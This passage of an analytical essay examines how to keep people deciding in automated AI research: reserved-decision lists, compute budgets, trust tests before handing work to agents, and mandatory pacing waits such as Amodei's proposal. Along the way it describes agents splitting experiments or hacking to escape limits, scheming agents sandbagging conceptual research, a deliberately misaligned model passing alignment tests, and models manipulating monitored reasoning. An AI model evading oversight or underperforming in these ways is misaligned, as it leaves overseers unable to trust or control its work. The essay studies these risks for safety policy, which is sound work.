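The nine days that people give up include integration, though. Someone who has one day to approve a design must rely on an agent's account of how the parts fit together. A list that covers only approvals therefore reduces the human share but probably leaves people less informed. If people spent three more days on integration, the cycle would take 5 days, still less than half of 10.9 days.

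Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a US government standards centre could draw up a general list of decisions. It could include approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model internally or externally, weakening the oversight of agents, choosing which saved version of a model to develop further, and pausing work for safety reasons. Epoch AI's list of research tasks covers some of these, such as committing a lot of computing power to a project, but leaves out weakening the oversight of agents.

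Some of the candidates for human approval look doubtful. Agents may want to scale up experiments many times a day, and approving each one would soon cause approval fatigue. Pistillo and colleagues also mention shutting down agents and training runs, but a monitor can stop a dangerous run sooner than people can, so it seems better for people to decide only whether to restart it.

A list also doesn't cover a research direction that agents take in many small steps, none of which needs approval. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the resources that agents can use without asking, especially computing power for experiments. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips can do only limited harm with this freedom, while one that designs and tests its own successor could do far more. They cite an October 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement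 and Automated AI Research and Development*, which treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs.

A company could put this into practice with a computing budget. Agents could pursue any work within the budget, and a person would decide on anything larger. Agents that can coordinate would have to share a budget, because otherwise a hundred of them could split one large experiment into a hundred small ones.

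The limits also have to hold when agents try to get around them. Automatic safeguards block only the actions that someone has defined as risky, and users can change the definitions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. Making it technically impossible for agents to start a large run without a person's credentials would be safer still, although agents with strong hacking skills have already escaped some restrictions.

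### What the companies have promised so far

According to Pistillo and colleagues, it is still unclear which decisions any leading company will reserve for humans however capable its agents become. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions but has not named them. OpenAI says its people set priorities and decide on deployment, but this describes its current practice, which it could change without breaking a promise.

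OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It has also tightened its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models uses tools. The monitors need roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch.

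That expense is a much smaller burden than a human step that slows research tenfold, but the money pays for AI review. This review improves human decisions only if the monitors escalate the right issues to people.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls keeping people part of the process the core challenge of automating AI research, but his essay *An Alien Mind* does not specify which part of the work people would keep. If companies had to publish lists of the decisions they reserve for people, outsiders could at least notice when a company removed one.

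### Automating checkable research first

Carlsmith proposes that AI first take over the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Developers would then use that research to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

A recent result in mathematics shows how much human time a reliable check can save. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish what the agents wrote. Nobody has to read it all, because a computer verified the proof. People only have to check that it proves the statement they wanted.

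Nobody has a comparable check for the claim that a model is not scheming, so Carlsmith's second stage works indirectly. People can evaluate research by examining either the research itself or the process that produced it. Automated researchers could help people examine the research itself by testing which kinds of AI assistance let them judge work they couldn't judge alone. Carlsmith is unsure how far such assistance can go, and doubts it would enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

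Automated researchers could help people examine the process by studying how agents apply what they learn from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. For example, they could take questions with known answers, train an agent without using those answers, and then measure how often it is right. If agents trained in a certain way were honest and correct on many kinds of such questions, people would have some reason to trust them on conceptual ones.

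This order would first reduce the amount of human work and later make human judgement better informed. Suppose that experiments or proofs can replace 7 of the 10 days of human work in the 100-day cycle. At k = 100, the cycle then takes about 4 days, and people spend their remaining 3 days on the questions that most need them. Better evaluation methods would improve their decisions, even if those decisions still took 3 days.

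The plan needs agents that are not scheming, or people who can detect scheming. A scheming agent could do excellent research where people can check the results but deliberately hold back on conceptual research, so its good record would be misleading. Carlsmith also lists more practical obstacles: alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, and companies may not devote enough computing power, staff or time to it.

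Time may be the hardest to guarantee, because the second stage depends on results from the first. Neither of Anthropic's April and August studies tested whether such results help people judge conceptual work.

Carlsmith argues that automated alignment research would be useful even if it fell short of this, because it could produce evidence of danger. A company might learn that it can't make conceptual research reliable and should not continue. That knowledge helps only if the company is willing and able to stop.

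### Handing over after tests of trustworthiness

Josh Clymer proposed a more complete handover in *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?*, a February 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog. Clymer wants developers to aim to replace themselves with AI agents once they can show the agents are at least as trustworthy as the people they replace. He assumes that the agents are not far beyond human ability and that developers have about a year to study and adjust them.

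Until the handover, people keep their authority and concentrate on one very important judgement. After it, h is zero. Clymer's proposal is therefore a condition for safely ending people's authority over designs, not a way to preserve it.

Even a perfect test record gives limited assurance. If an agent passes all of 300 independent tests, developers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. An agent that makes 10,000 important decisions could still get up to about 100 of them wrong. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 tests without a failure. A company could run that many, but the calculation works only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work.

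Being as trustworthy as a human may also be too low a standard for AI agents. One researcher with poor judgement does limited damage because colleagues have different weaknesses, but thousands of copies of one agent would all share the same weaknesses.

Developers can check their alignment tests by running them on models they have deliberately misaligned. Anthropic trained one such model, called Hacker-Opus. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models. If Hacker-Opus can pass a set of tests, another model's passing them doesn't justify handing decisions over to it.

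The agents would also have to remain trustworthy when they train and evaluate their successors. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents build more capable agents with the same fault. Even a small risk per generation accumulates. If each generation had a 98 percent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that every successor was trustworthy would be 82 percent over ten generations and 55 percent over thirty.

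Companies may also not have time for Clymer's year of study. In the earlier illustration of the lag, the dangerous level of capability was six months away, so developers could take a year only if someone slowed capabilities progress.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

Pacing leaves people's share of the decisions unchanged and slows down what they have to keep up with. The most modest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and numbered 1,386 by mid-November. Mowshowitz stresses that they asked the US government only to help prepare tools for pacing and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

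Preparing for a slowdown seems worthwhile even for people who doubt that one will be necessary, because improvising one would take a long time. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. The letter alone doesn't give reviewers extra time, though.

Pachocki went further in September, arguing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

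An important source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their written reasoning, and its evaluations indicate that this is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. People will probably need more time, or new methods, to reach the same confidence as before.

Pachocki also gives a reason to keep training smarter models quickly: the world needs aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, considers this circular and somewhat at odds with the call to slow down. The two are easier to reconcile if the slowdown covers everyone, because it would then also delay the most dangerous attackers. A slowdown would not stop people from misusing existing models, so some defensive work would have to continue.

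Anthropic says it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did too. It writes that an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. None of these questions has an accepted answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is starting a research project on the problem with an initial $875,000 grant, notes that nobody has agreed on which signs of AI self-improvement should lead to a pause.

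In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the state lawmakers who sponsored three AI safety laws called on companies to agree on a pacing framework. They want the companies to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. This is the right condition for ending a slowdown if the worry is that alignment research will miss its deadline. But alignment and capabilities have no common scale, so companies could argue indefinitely about whether the condition had been met.

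Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Such a delay would leave time for research at a human pace. But it would have to last more than a decade while governments and competitors change, and someone would still have to decide which research leads to superintelligence.

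### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a much shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

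*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the CEO's essay also disclosed a training delay at the company.

A legally required wait could keep human decisions from putting a company behind its competitors. Suppose that people need three weeks to weigh the safety evidence on a new model and decide whether it may work on its successor. Without the law, a competitor that let AI decide would gain almost three weeks with every model. If the law made both companies hold each model back for 60 days, the competitor would gain nothing by removing people. In the break-even rule, the wait lowers the risk of delay because a less careful company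 can't use the time to get ahead.

The limit would also matter more as AI gets faster. It would slow a company that now takes many months to build each model much less than one whose AI could build a model in a week. Even with infinitely fast AI, a company could go through at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

Closing a large gap would still take several waits. In the starting case of the earlier illustration, researchers needed 16 months to finish the alignment work, and capabilities reached the dangerous level in six. Making up the ten-month gap would take five waits of 60 days, or between three and four of 90 days. This assumes that capabilities do not advance during each wait, but a company could keep improving its next model with older AI.

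The law would also have to define "much stronger." If it compared each model only with the one just before it, a company could make ten improvements of 10 percent, each too small to trigger a wait, and end up with a model 2.6 times as capable as the one it started with, on whatever scale the law used. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait.

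The proposal is about using a model in AI research. If a company is allowed to sell the model in the meantime, the people who approve its release will still face commercial pressure to hurry.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted one class of models

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 are a small real-world example of what a company does with computing power it can no longer use for its strongest models. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI then restricted it to more secure research environments.

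OpenAI reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed.

These percentages are enough to work out how large each part was. If A is the computing power for Astra-class models before the restriction and B is the amount for all other models, then

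0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times as large as A. With the earlier total set to 100, this gives:

| | Before the restriction | In the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The restriction clearly slowed the work it targeted but hardly reduced the total. OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures also measure what a restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

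Whether the shift is a problem depends on the purpose of the restriction. If OpenAI wanted to contain a dangerous model until it had secured its surroundings, work on less capable models did little harm. If the purpose were to give alignment research time to catch up, the shift would undo part of the benefit, because researchers can develop training methods on weaker models and apply them to stronger ones later.

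The cut may also have reduced safety research. In the weeks before 7 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments had gone to runs that tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI says it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving to the new environments, which should have limited the loss.

A pacing rule could avoid some of these problems by also covering how the computing power is used. The fall in Astra-class work was about 15 percent of the total. If OpenAI had assigned all of it to alignment research on weaker models, the restriction would have slowed capabilities and sped up alignment. OpenAI writes that discussions of pacing should include how best to use computing power that falls under new controls.

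One week at one company doesn't establish that 85 percent is typical. Researchers can move experiments from one model to another within days. They would probably find it harder to replace a very large training run planned for months, so a rule on such runs might reduce the total more.

### Lost leads and hidden violations

The most common objection to pacing is that a company that slows down loses its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

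Companies' actions so far suggest that they can manage a short wait. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and writes that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's own waiting period is also two weeks, less than a quarter of the shortest wait in Amodei's proposal. Companies seem willing to wait weeks voluntarily, but there is no sign yet that any would wait months without a rule that binds its competitors.

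Such a rule needs verification. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build. The company expects to have much less time.

Measuring a company's total computing power from outside can reveal a general pause, but to check a rule about one class of models, inspectors need the company's records of what its chips are doing. In the Astra case, an inspector measuring only the total would have seen these workloads fall by about 2 percent, although OpenAI had cut its Astra-class work by more than half. Checking Amodei's wait would also require company records, since outsiders can't see which model a research agent runs on. Evaluators inside the companies could check this if they had access to the records. It isn't a good sign that Anthropic dropped METR's planned check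 of how it divides its computing power.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to serve themselves at the expense of competitors or the public.

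Sacks had made related criticisms in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports the argument that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Sacks would rather discipline them through product liability than a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn new attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

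The suspicion is reasonable about testing and reporting, because these cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a large one. Whether the 60-to-90-day wait would protect the leading companies depends on what the law compares a new model with. If a model counts as much stronger only when it surpasses the best in the industry, the wait works against the leaders, because their competitors can catch up in the meantime. If the law compares each model with the same company's earlier ones, everyone has to wait, and a company that is behind but improving faster finds it harder to overtake. Sacks's criticism is stronger against this second kind of rule.

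Sacks is right that a company can slow down today without asking anyone, but if it does so alone, it falls behind competitors that continue. Liability would apply to all of them, but only after someone has been harmed, and it deters the largest accidents least. The EU's strict product liability rules, which start to apply on 9 December 2026, will provide some evidence of how well liability works.
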